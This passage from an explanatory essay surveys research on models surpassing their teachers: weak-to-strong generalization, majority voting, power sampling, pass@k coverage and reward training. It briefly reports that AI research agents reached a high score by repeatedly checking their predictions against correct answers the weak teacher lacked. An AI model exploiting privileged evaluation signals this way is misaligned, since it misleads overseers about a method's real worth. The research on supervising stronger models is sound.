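The second experiment tested selection, in which the people who know a subject write more about it. Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 groups and gave each expert a different accuracy, s, in each group. An expert who came to a fact in that group wrote it down with probability

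αs + (1 − α)

An expert writes about everything equally at α = 0 and never writes about a group they know nothing about at α = 1. The researchers tried values of α from 0.8 to 1, with experts who knew 1% or 10% of all the facts. In both cases, the model's accuracy rose with α and was nearly perfect when there were enough experts.

The results are impressive given how little the experts know, but these experts are also unusually inclined to write about what they do know. Even at α = 0.8, they are five times as likely to write down a fact from a group they know perfectly as one from a group they know nothing about. Suppose an expert knows 1% of the facts perfectly and is wrong about all the rest. At α = 1, everything they write is true. At α = 0.8, about 5% is true, so the model still depends on the other 95% being scattered among many different wrong answers. The experiment didn't cover the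 case where people who know little about a subject write about it more than specialists do, as sometimes happens on the internet.

In theory, selection can also overcome misconceptions that most non-experts share. But the experiment, as Abreu and colleagues describe it, gave each expert separate random errors, so it doesn't show how much specialist writing a model needs to overcome a popular mistake.

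### Facts that no expert knew

In the third experiment, no expert could answer the test questions alone. Each expert knew one group of facts perfectly and nothing else, while each question took two steps that needed different experts, like the earlier question about the award won by a film's writer. The researchers trained a larger model, Llama 3.2 with a billion weights, on 6 million paragraphs of single facts and 80,000 two-step facts. Each two-step fact lay within one expert's knowledge and showed the model what a two-step answer looks like.

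| Method | Accuracy on questions that no expert could answer |
|---|---|
| Guessing the most common answer of the right type | about 20% |
| Standard training | 34% |
| More varied wording of the single facts | 37% |
| Writing out the intermediate step first | over 60% |

The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly, but with standard training they still failed to combine the two facts needed for an answer about two thirds of the time. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples, but a single expert knows only a limited number of them. Varying the wording of these examples made no difference, and in preliminary tests a bigger model helped little.

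This is the only result in this group that goes beyond what any teacher could have said, and it is modest. The improvement over guessing is 14 percentage points, or over 40 if the model names the screenwriter first. The experts in this experiment also made no mistakes. If they were unreliable, an error in either step could make a two-step answer wrong.

### Students that start out knowing more than their teachers

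Research on weak-to-strong generalization has produced a superficially similar result, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's answers and then outperforms it. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the experiment in 2023 as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, summarise the 2023 finding that a GPT-4-level model supervised only by a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial part of the performance difference between them.

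Researchers usually express this as the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70%, and the same student trained on correct answers scores 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

Unlike ChessFormer, the student has already learned a great deal from other text. The teacher's answers may mostly show it which task to do, and the student then does the task with what it already knows. *DC-W2S* (2026) attributes the gain to the student's "superior internal representations". *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes another explanation, that the student cannot fit the teacher's mistakes. Either way, beating GPT-2 doesn't mean the student has beaten the people whose writing it learned from earlier.

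Prior knowledge isn't always necessary, though. Zeinalpour and Najafi analyse a teacher and a student that are identical linear models, trained in the same way. The student sees only the teacher's predictions on m new examples. If m is at least the number of weights, the student reproduces the teacher exactly, including its errors. If m is smaller, the student can copy only part of what the teacher learned, and under some conditions that part includes more of the signal than of the noise. If m is too small, the student learns too little of the signal. The pruned decision trees in the flight experiments were similarly unable to copy every mistake, because they were too small.

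The gain can be large in such simplified models. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds that under favourable conditions the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's. If better training cuts the teacher's error to a tenth, the student's falls to about a hundredth. Under other conditions, the gain is smaller or disappears.

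Practical results have been weaker. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that weakly supervised students perform worse than those trained on correct answers, and that a teacher's confident errors can do much more damage when the new examples differ from the old ones. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its framework, training on weak labels doesn't generally lead to the right answer even with unlimited data, because both the student's earlier training and the new labels are biased.

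Wen, Qiu and colleagues report a much higher score in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two of them spent a week tuning four earlier methods for judging which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97. But the agents could have their predictions scored against the correct answers as often as they liked, so their search for a method used information that the weak teacher didn't have.

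Several of the agents' methods also relied heavily on the student's existing knowledge. One elicited the strong model's preferences before training and used them to estimate when the teacher was wrong. Another worked on mathematics but failed on programming, where the student's predictions before training were much weaker. When Wen and colleagues tried the preference-based method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data, it gained only half a point, within the noise. They attribute this to the weak signal in the model's preferences and suspect that a better way of eliciting them might have worked.

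## Voting and sharpening with language models

ChessFormer writes a move in a few characters, so always choosing the most likely character is close to taking a vote on the move. A language model may write hundreds of tokens before it reaches the answer to a mathematics problem, and it rarely writes the same solution twice, so a vote on whole solutions would usually have no winner. In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed voting on only the final answers, a method known as self-consistency.

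### Voting on final answers

The computer samples several solutions to the same problem, extracts the final answer from each and returns the most common one. If solution xᵢ ends in the answer A(xᵢ), the winner is

arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1[A(xᵢ) = a]

where 1[ ] equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. Suppose a model reaches the answer 12 by three routes, each with probability 0.2, and the answer 15 by a single route with probability 0.4. The most probable solution ends in 15, but 60% of samples end in 12, so a large vote returns 12. The method works when correct solutions agree with one another more often than wrong ones do.

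Voting among a language model's answers often beats taking a single sample. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, drew eight solutions per problem from three models with 4 to 9 billion weights. On a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems and a set of university physics problems, the vote beat a single sample in all six comparisons, by 3.5 to 12.7 percentage points. The largest gain was for Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, which went from 21.5% to 34.1% on the mathematics problems.

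As with Condorcet's juries, extra votes help on questions where the model's most common answer is right and hurt where it is wrong. The total score can therefore rise and then fall as votes are added. This happens, for example, on a test with two options per question if the model gives the right answer 90% of the time on half of the questions and 45% of the time on the other half.

| Votes | Right on the easier half | Right on the harder half | Total score |
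|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 45% | 67.5% |
| 5 | 99% | 41% | 69.9% |
| 11 | 100% | 37% | 68.3% |
| 101 | 100% | 16% | 57.8% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Five votes improve the score slightly, but 101 votes lower it by almost ten points. In *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that a vote among several solutions by the model Qwen3-4B scored 48.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while keeping the solution with the highest probability scored 52.3%. Voting did better in their other 11 comparisons.

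### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole texts

Voting requires final answers that a computer can compare. Sharpening doesn't, because it uses only the model's own probabilities, but there are two ways to do it. A low temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately. With α = 1/T, the probability of a whole text x becomes

low temperature: Πₜ [ p(xₜ | earlier tokens)^α / Σᵥ p(v | earlier tokens)^α ]

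where v runs over all possible next tokens. The power distribution instead raises the probability of the whole text to the power α and rescales once:

power distribution: p(x)^α / Σₓ′ p(x′)^α

where x′ runs over all possible texts. The two formulas can favour different first tokens. Take the earlier example in which the most common answer lost at a low temperature because it began with the less common word. Call that answer "A C" and the other two "B D" and "B E", and let α be 4.

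| Answer | Model's probability | Low temperature | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| B D | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| B E | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

Low-temperature sampling sharpens the probabilities of the first tokens without accounting for what follows. B has a probability of 0.6 and A has 0.4. Their fourth powers are 0.1296 and 0.0256, so B is chosen 84% of the time. The power distribution sharpens the probabilities of whole answers. The one answer that starts with A has a weight of 0.4⁴, or 0.0256, and the two that start with B have a combined weight of 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, or 0.0162, so A is chosen 61% of the time.

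Karan and Du (2025) give a similar example in *Reasoning with Sampling* and argue that the difference matters for reasoning, where an early token can look promising but lead only to individually improbable continuations. But a probable text is not necessarily correct. If "B D" and "B E" were two derivations of the same final answer, that answer would win a vote with 60%, while the power distribution would favour the other answer.

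### Matching a reward-trained model without rewards

Nobody can calculate the power distribution directly, since the sum in its denominator covers every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method from statistics. The computer writes a draft x, picks a random position in it, keeps everything before that position and writes a new ending. It accepts the new version x′ with probability

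min{1, [p(x′)^α q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α q(x′ | x)]}

where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ as a revision of x. The denominator of the power distribution cancels out of this ratio. If each version is equally likely to be proposed from the other and the new one is half as probable, the computer accepts it with probability (1/2)⁴, or one in sixteen. After enough revisions, the drafts follow the power distribution, though for long texts "enough" can be an enormous number. Karan and Du added text in blocks of 192 tokens and tried ten revisions per block. On mathematics problems, this required nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

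They compared the results with those from GRPO, a widely used form of reward training, which they applied to the same models using problems from the MATH training set. The tests were MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems), HumanEval (164 programming problems) and GPQA. Each figure is the percentage of problems solved when the model submits one answer.

| Model | Test | Unmodified sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reward training |
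|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
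| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

With the two Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of reward training on mathematics and science and did better on programming, which the reward training hadn't covered. The largest difference was on HumanEval, where Phi scored 73.2% with power sampling and 13.4% with reward training. That gap is weak evidence for power sampling, because reward training had made Phi worse at programming.

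Most of the improvement on MATH500 came from lowering the temperature, which takes no extra computation. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, low temperature accounted for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained. Low-temperature sampling is also a safer baseline for comparing studies, because its reported scores vary less. Karan and Du report 49.8% for unmodified sampling from Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, while two later papers report 39.0% and 35.9% for the same model and test. All three report between 62% and 63.1% for low-temperature sampling.

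Karan and Du also measured the probability that the base model assigned to each method's solutions. The reward-trained model's solutions were concentrated where the base model's probabilities were highest, and those from power sampling had slightly lower probabilities. This fits the idea that reward training mostly sharpens what a model already does, at least for models and training runs of this size.

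### Why the samplers help

*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) speeds up power sampling by extending 64 candidate texts in parallel. Each candidate has a weight that corrects for the difference between low-temperature sampling and the power distribution. When a few candidates hold most of the weight, the method copies them and drops others. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, it took 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling, while Karan and Du's method took 28 times as long. The two methods had similar scores (71.5% and 70.6%).

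Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that neither Power-SMC nor Karan and Du's method samples from the power distribution. In their test of Power-SMC, the effective number of candidates fell from 64 to eight after 64 tokens, and the finished texts had only six distinct beginnings among them. The outputs were about equally probable whether α was 1.5, 2 or 4, although the target distribution changes a great deal between those values. At high α, Karan and Du's method accepted almost no revisions except those that were more probable than the current text, and then got stuck.

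If the samplers succeed only by finding probable texts, simpler rules should work as well. Talwar and colleagues tried generating 16 texts at a low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeping the four most probable and copying them. Another rule is to choose the finished text with the highest average log-probability per token. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Test | Low temperature | Power-SMC | Pruning unfinished texts | Choosing a finished text | Training towards the power distribution |
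|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 63.1 | 70.6 | 70.0 | 67.2 | collapsed |
| | GPQA | 31.4 | 31.9 | 29.7 | 32.2 | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 75.4 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 77.0 | 78.4 |
| | GPQA | 35.1 | 35.8 | 32.6 | 36.5 | 41.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 43.6 |
| | GPQA | 29.4 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 28.7 | 29.2 |

On MATH500, pruning achieved about 80% of Power-SMC's gain over low-temperature sampling with Phi, and more than 90% with the two Qwen models. On GPQA, Power-SMC hardly improved on low-temperature sampling, and pruning did worse than low-temperature sampling with all three models. The accuracy tests left out Karan and Du's own sampler, so the argument against it is based on how it behaves rather than on a comparison of scores.

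The last column shows what happened when Talwar and colleagues aimed at the power distribution more accurately. They trained a new model π to maximise

E[(α − 1) log p(x)] − KL(π ‖ p)

where p is the original model, the average is over texts that π writes, and KL measures how far π has moved from p. The best possible π is proportional to p(x) × e^((α − 1) log p(x)), which equals p(x)^α. The reward is the original model's own log-probability, so the training adds no outside information about which answers are right.

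This gave the best scores of any method for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including 41.0% on GPQA. (According to the paper's text, choosing a finished text did better on GPQA, but its table shows the reverse.) Phi did worse on MATH500 with this method than with Power-SMC. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short answers, which follows from the formula. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token text is about 13,000 times as probable as a 100-token one. Raising both probabilities to the fourth power increases the ratio to about 3 × 10¹⁶. The imperfect samplers avoid this collapse because they don't get close enough to their target.

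### Evidence that the search matters

Azizi and colleagues compared Power-SMC with choosing the most probable of 64 finished texts, and Power-SMC did better in all six comparisons. But they ranked the texts by total probability, which favours short ones. When Talwar and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, ranking by the total scored 62.6% and ranking by the average per token scored 67.2%.

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in another paper called *Reasoning with Sampling*, used the average and gave the simpler method at least as many tokens. Their sampler starts revisions where the model's uncertainty about the next token jumps, whereas Karan and Du's starts them at random points. If a solution's proof strategy is set at token 10 of 1,000, a random starting point is early enough to change it only about 1% of the time. Zhou and colleagues tested their approach by rewriting solutions 16 times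 from different points. When they started at large jumps, 63% of the final answers were distinct, compared with 47% at the smallest jumps.

The change improved on random starting points in all 20 combinations of model and test, though sometimes by only 0.1 points. It also beat choosing among finished low-temperature texts in five of six comparisons. This suggests that revising a text partway through can find solutions that choosing among finished texts misses. The results don't settle the dispute, because Talwar and colleagues' pruning rule also intervenes partway through, and Zhou and colleagues didn't compare their sampler with it.

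A flaw that Theodoropoulos and colleagues found in the earlier code supports part of the criticism. A revision could shorten a text but never lengthen it again, so the sampler could not reach the correct distribution however long it ran. The team fixed this and ran several chains of revisions at different values of α, letting the chains exchange texts. A chain with a low α explores more freely, and exchanges pass its better texts to chains with a higher α. With the same number of chains and the same amount of computation, exchanging texts raised accuracy in every comparison, for example from 86.0% to 88.0% on MATH500 with Qwen3-8B.

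The gains are much smaller for models that have already had more training. Talwar and colleagues found that on MATH500, a low temperature added 24.1 points to the score of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B but only 2.3 points to that of the Instruct version. Theodoropoulos and colleagues report that the original power sampling scored 82.2% with Qwen3-8B, slightly below the 83.9% from standard sampling. If the further training had already sharpened these models, a sampler would have less room to improve them.

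### More probability on right answers, worse votes

Sharpening a model before taking a vote can turn a winning vote into a losing one, even when it makes a single answer more likely to be right. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by two routes with probability 0.2 each and one particular wrong answer by a single route with probability 0.3. The remaining 0.3 is spread over thirty other wrong answers. Sharpening with α = 2 changes the probabilities as follows.

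| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer (two routes) | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Main wrong answer (one route) | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Thirty other wrong answers together | 0.30 | 0.02 |

The right answer gains six points, mostly from the scattered mistakes. The main wrong answer gains 22 points because all its probability is on one route, and it now wins the vote.

Yang and colleagues found this pattern in one of their test settings. Sharpening raised the average probability of the right answer from 0.433 to 0.464 but lowered its average lead over the strongest wrong answer from 0.132 to −0.072. Across three models and three tests, sharpening with α = 4 lowered the score of the combined answer in seven of nine cases. The largest drop was 18.5 points, for Nemotron on the mathematics problems. This left the weighted vote at 15.7%, below the 21.5% for a single sample.

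However, they reweighted the eight ordinary samples instead of drawing new ones from the power distribution. They weighted each vote by p(x)³, since sampling had already supplied the first factor of p(x). If one solution's log-probability is 10 higher than another's, which is a small difference for texts hundreds of tokens long, its vote counts about 10¹³ times as much. The vote then amounts to picking the most probable of the eight texts, which favours short ones. Yang and colleagues found that a weighted vote agreed with repeated sampling on 99.55% of 1,118 questions, but they weighted candidates from a run of Power-SMC instead of ordinary samples. The losses may therefore differ in size with a true power sampler, though the arithmetic of the example would still apply.

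They also tried weighting each solution by its rank among the eight, with weights that level off near the top. This weighting did better than an equal vote in five of the nine cases and was never more than about a point worse.

### Models compared with other models

These papers compare different models, or different ways of sampling from the same model. Karan and Du say that power sampling from a small model matches a reward-trained copy of that model. Theodoropoulos and colleagues report that their method brought Qwen3.5-9B to 85.9% on GPQA, against 85.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5, but GPT-5 is also a model, and dates from 2025. None of the papers gives human scores for its tests, so the results don't show that sharpening surpasses even the weakest of Cunningham's baselines.

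The demonstrators are also much harder to identify than in the chess experiments. A base model learns from a mixture of texts whose writers range from people who could solve every problem in MATH500 to people who couldn't solve any. A small model also makes mistakes that the people it learned from would not have made, so some of the gain from sharpening may only recover ability lost in imitation. Several of the models had already been trained beyond imitation before the experiments began. Zhou and colleagues describe both Phi models they tested as instruction-tuned, and Azizi and colleagues describe Qwen3-4B as "reasoning-tuned".

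The results for the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B are therefore the most relevant to the argument for a cap. They show that a model can produce much better answers than a single unmodified sample suggests. In Karan and Du's test, the models solved about half of the MATH500 problems with plain sampling and 71% to 75% with power sampling, without any change to their weights. But people had written answers to all of these problems before the tests. The same methods achieved far less on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues' best score on the 2026 AIME, a competition for strong secondary school students, was 13.1%, up from 4.8% with unmodified sampling.

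## How far repeated sampling reaches into a language model's distribution

Voting and low temperatures work when the model already gives a good answer fairly often. Finding a rarer good answer requires drawing many samples and having a way to identify it among them.

Softmax gives every token some probability, so repeated sampling can in principle produce any finite text. The same is true of a program that picks tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, but that program would need about 10⁵⁰⁰ tries on average to write one particular proof of 100 tokens.

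The guarantee also fails if the software discards unlikely tokens, as it often does. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled with a "top-p" setting of 0.95 in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. At each step, this setting keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. A solution that needs even one token from outside that set has zero probability, no matter how many samples are drawn.

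### How many samples a rare answer takes

Suppose each sample solves a problem with probability s, independently of the others. All n samples fail with probability (1 − s)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

coverage = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If the chance s that a single sample succeeds is one in a million, a million samples give a 63% chance of at least one success, and about 3 million give 95%. For any small s, a 95% chance takes about 3/s samples. By the same rule, after n failures in a row, s could still plausibly be as high as 3/n.

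Researchers usually report the average over a set of problems, known as coverage or pass@k, where k is the number of samples. They draw N samples for each problem, count the c correct ones and calculate the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

With 10 samples, two of them correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from models that are long out of date.

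| Model | Problems | Coverage, one sample | Coverage, many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests (programming contests) | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite (faults in real software) | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |

With 250 samples, a weaker model covered more of the SWE-bench Lite problems than the best system at the time, which solved 43% in one attempt.

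The Gemma result also shows how unevenly a model's chances vary from problem to problem. If Gemma had a 0.02% chance of solving any given problem on each try, it would have solved about 86% of them in 10,000 samples. It solved 7.1%, so its chance on most problems must have been far below the average. Several Pythia models, including one with 12 billion weights, solved no CodeContests problems in 10,000 tries.

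As k grows, the easier problems are soon used up and each further gain takes many more samples. Brown and colleagues found that coverage c often followed the curve

c ≈ exp(a kᵇ)

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to each model and task. With a = −2 and b = −0.3, for example, coverage is 14% for one sample, 61% for 100 and 88% for 10,000. The curve fitted some results poorly, including those of one Llama model on formal proofs, so it isn't a safe guide to what a billion samples would achieve.

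### Checking each step

Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten. A whole sample is right with probability 10⁻¹⁰, so finding a correct solution takes about 10 billion samples on average. But if a checker can judge each step as soon as the model writes it, the model can retry the first step until it is right, which takes about ten attempts, and then move on to the second. The whole solution takes about 100 attempts, each one step long.

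The search can work with an imperfect judge. If the judge accepts every right step and 5% of wrong steps, about 69% of accepted steps are right, and all ten steps in a solution are right about 2.4% of the time. With a reliable check of the finished solution, the search still takes only about 2,800 attempts.

However, a suitable judge of single steps can be hard to find. The calculation assumes a judge that can identify which steps lead to the solution, but a proof checker can confirm only that a step is valid, and a valid step may not bring the proof closer to completion. Progress is easier to judge for programs, because the number of tests a program passes gives a rough measure of it.

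### Recognising the right sample

When answers can't be checked automatically, little of the extra coverage turns into correct final answers. Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 samples per problem on MATH, and the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They selected final answers by majority vote, by the score of a reward model (a model that estimates how good an answer is) and by a vote weighted by those scores. The accuracy of the best method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Majority voting can't select a correct answer that appears in one sample out of a thousand, and this reward model's scores didn't identify such answers either.

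Even a good evaluator can fail when right answers are rare. If it accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

s / (s + f(1 − s))

Suppose a language model writes a million programs, of which one in 100,000 is correct, and a quick test accepts one in every 1,000 incorrect programs. About 1,010 programs pass, but only ten of them are correct. Searching for rarer answers therefore requires a stricter test.

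AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming contests, relied on this kind of mass sampling and filtering, and varied the descriptive tags in its prompts to make the samples more diverse. Brown and colleagues report that its performance was still improving at a million samples per problem. Contest problems suit this approach because they usually come with a few example inputs and outputs, which a computer can use to reject most wrong programs before submitting any.

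The tests can be faulty. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could pass a program on one run and fail the same program on another. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems that Brown and colleagues could check had tests that rejected a solution listed as correct. Also, the SWE-bench score of 56% is the share of problems for which at least one of 250 samples passed the tests used for grading. A programmer fixing a new bug wouldn't have those tests and would have to pick the right sample some other way.

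### What reward training does to coverage

If reward training only makes a model's existing solutions more frequent, the model it started from should, given enough samples, solve every problem that the trained model can. Yue and colleagues tested this on mathematics, programming and problems with images by comparing models trained with automatically checked rewards to their starting models. With one sample the trained models did better, but with tens or hundreds of samples the starting models overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems that includes a lot of physics, a starting model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 samples.

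An example with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves the first with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.01, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0. The average score on one attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%. But with 500 samples per problem, the average chance of at least one correct answer is 99.7% for the base model and only 50% for the trained one.

The training method helps explain why rare solutions get lost. GRPO, the method in Karan and Du's comparison, draws a small group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer is wrong, there is nothing to reinforce. Yue and colleagues trained with groups of eight. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of that size has only a 7.7% chance of containing a right answer. Meanwhile, training on easier problems changes the weights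 and may make the rare solution even rarer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that losses were concentrated on problems the model rarely solves. In its experiments, keeping the model close to its original distribution on those problems preserved the rare solutions. Larger groups may also help, but Yue and colleagues found only a slight improvement with groups of 32.

They even claim that every line of reasoning in the trained models was already present in the base models. As evidence, they report that a base model assigned high probability to its trained version's solutions. But that comparison covered only two competition problems, with 16 solutions per model for each, so it can't rule out new reasoning elsewhere.

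Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, counted individual problems because an average can hide gains and losses that cancel out. In the main comparisons of their 2026 revision, they drew between 1,024 and 16,384 samples per problem, depending on the test. The table shows the counts for ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model given unusually long reward training.

| Solved at least once by | Mathematics | Other subjects | Total |
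|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 1,349 | 1,039 | 2,388 |
| Only the trained model | 9 | 39 | 48 |
| Only the starting model | 62 | 113 | 175 |
| Neither | 127 | 666 | 793 |

Some of these changes are probably due to chance. If a model solves a problem once in n samples on average, exactly one of two separate sets of n samples from it will contain a solution 47% of the time. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so the imbalance of 48 to 175 is better evidence than either number alone. The imbalance was much smaller for the largest models. Phi4-Reason-Plus, with 14 billion weights, gained 16 problems and lost 23, which could easily be chance.

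Falling behind the starting model at 8,192 samples also matters little to someone who can draw only one. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, the first version of ProRL gave the right answer 96% of the time and its starting model 12%, although both solved every puzzle within 2,048 tries. On a task that involves counting legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and its starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model scored 40% and ProRL 30%.

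Wu and colleagues also compared reward training with supervised training on worked solutions, using the same starting model and problems. With 256 samples, supervised training kept or raised coverage on all six mathematics tests, while reward training lowered it on four. On Minerva, the starting model covered 63% of the problems, the reward-trained model 55% and the supervised model 67%. The losses therefore seem to come from reward training rather than from further training in general.

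### Lucky answers

A model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and the chance of this grows with the number of attempts. Answers on the AIME, the school mathematics competition from the previous section, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Guessing at random 1,024 times per problem would produce the right answer at least once on about 64% of the problems.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that this explains much of the base models' apparent advantage. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one sample has both the right answer and a correct chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a reward-trained version. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as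 Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME math competitions at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended.

They also explain why a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose 30% of a model's solutions use correct reasoning, and these reach the right answer 90% of the time, while flawed solutions reach it 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Solutions with correct reasoning average 0.49 above this and flawed ones 0.21 below, so GRPO makes correct reasoning more frequent. This works only if correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does, and the improvement isn't guaranteed to extend to problems outside the training set.

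The stricter measure depends on the model that judges the reasoning. Wen and colleagues used one with 8 billion weights, ran it several times on each solution and checked some of its verdicts by hand. If the judge wrongly accepts even one of 1,024 samples, the problem counts as solved, which would help the base model. But the judge might also reject sound reasoning because the base model presents it untidily. Even by this measure, the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, perhaps because its training had covered only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

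Lucky answers also can't explain all of the earlier results. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where a guess will almost never pass a full set of tests. They also read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25. For hard AIME problems, they found one for five of six, a very small sample. So it seems likely that pass@k overstates base models' ability on math problems with short answers, and that reward training can still make a model lose some genuine solutions.

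### Training that reaches new solutions

The 48 gains in the table are one sign that reward training can extend a model's reach. The 2025 paper that introduced ProRL shares four authors with *The Invisible Leash?* and claims in its title that the method "expands reasoning boundaries". The disagreement is partly about which tasks to count. On three kinds of puzzle, ProRL's first version stayed ahead of its starting model up to the largest number of samples Wu and colleagues tried, but across all their tests the losses were larger than the gains.

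In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report a much sharper case. They turned a 2010 computer game about building robot-sorting factories into programming puzzles in a language they had invented, so the model couldn't have seen any solutions. On one family of puzzles, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights never succeeded in 128 tries per puzzle. Training with a pass-or-fail reward failed because no program ever earned it. They then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, until the model occasionally solved a whole puzzle, and switched to pass-or-fail. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

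Like the judge in the ten-step calculation, partial credit led the model to a region where complete solutions were common enough to find. The result doesn't prove that complete solutions were absent before. Failing all 12,800 tries, 128 at each of 100 test puzzles, is still consistent with an average success rate of about one in 4,000. But going from that rate to success on nearly every try is a large practical gain.

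Several studies test whether reward training can teach a model to combine two skills it learned separately. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. Each test problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both. Some models also saw 100 or 300 worked examples of such sequences before reward training. The table gives the share of test problems solved at least once in 64 tries.

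| Model | Worked sequences seen | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| | 100 | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| | 300 | 89.3% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| | 100 | 7.3% | 32.2% |
| | 300 | 53.3% | 97.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 50.0% |
| | 100 | 63.3% | 99.1% |
| | 300 | 98.7% | 99.8% |

All three models could carry out each operation almost perfectly on its own. Without examples of sequences, the two Qwen models never produced a complete solution and learned nothing from the rewards. Gemma improved because it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries, which gave the rewards enough to reinforce. So a score of zero on test problems doesn't always mean that training has nothing to reinforce. With 100 examples, reward training raised coverage for all three models, so it did more than make frequent solutions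 more frequent.

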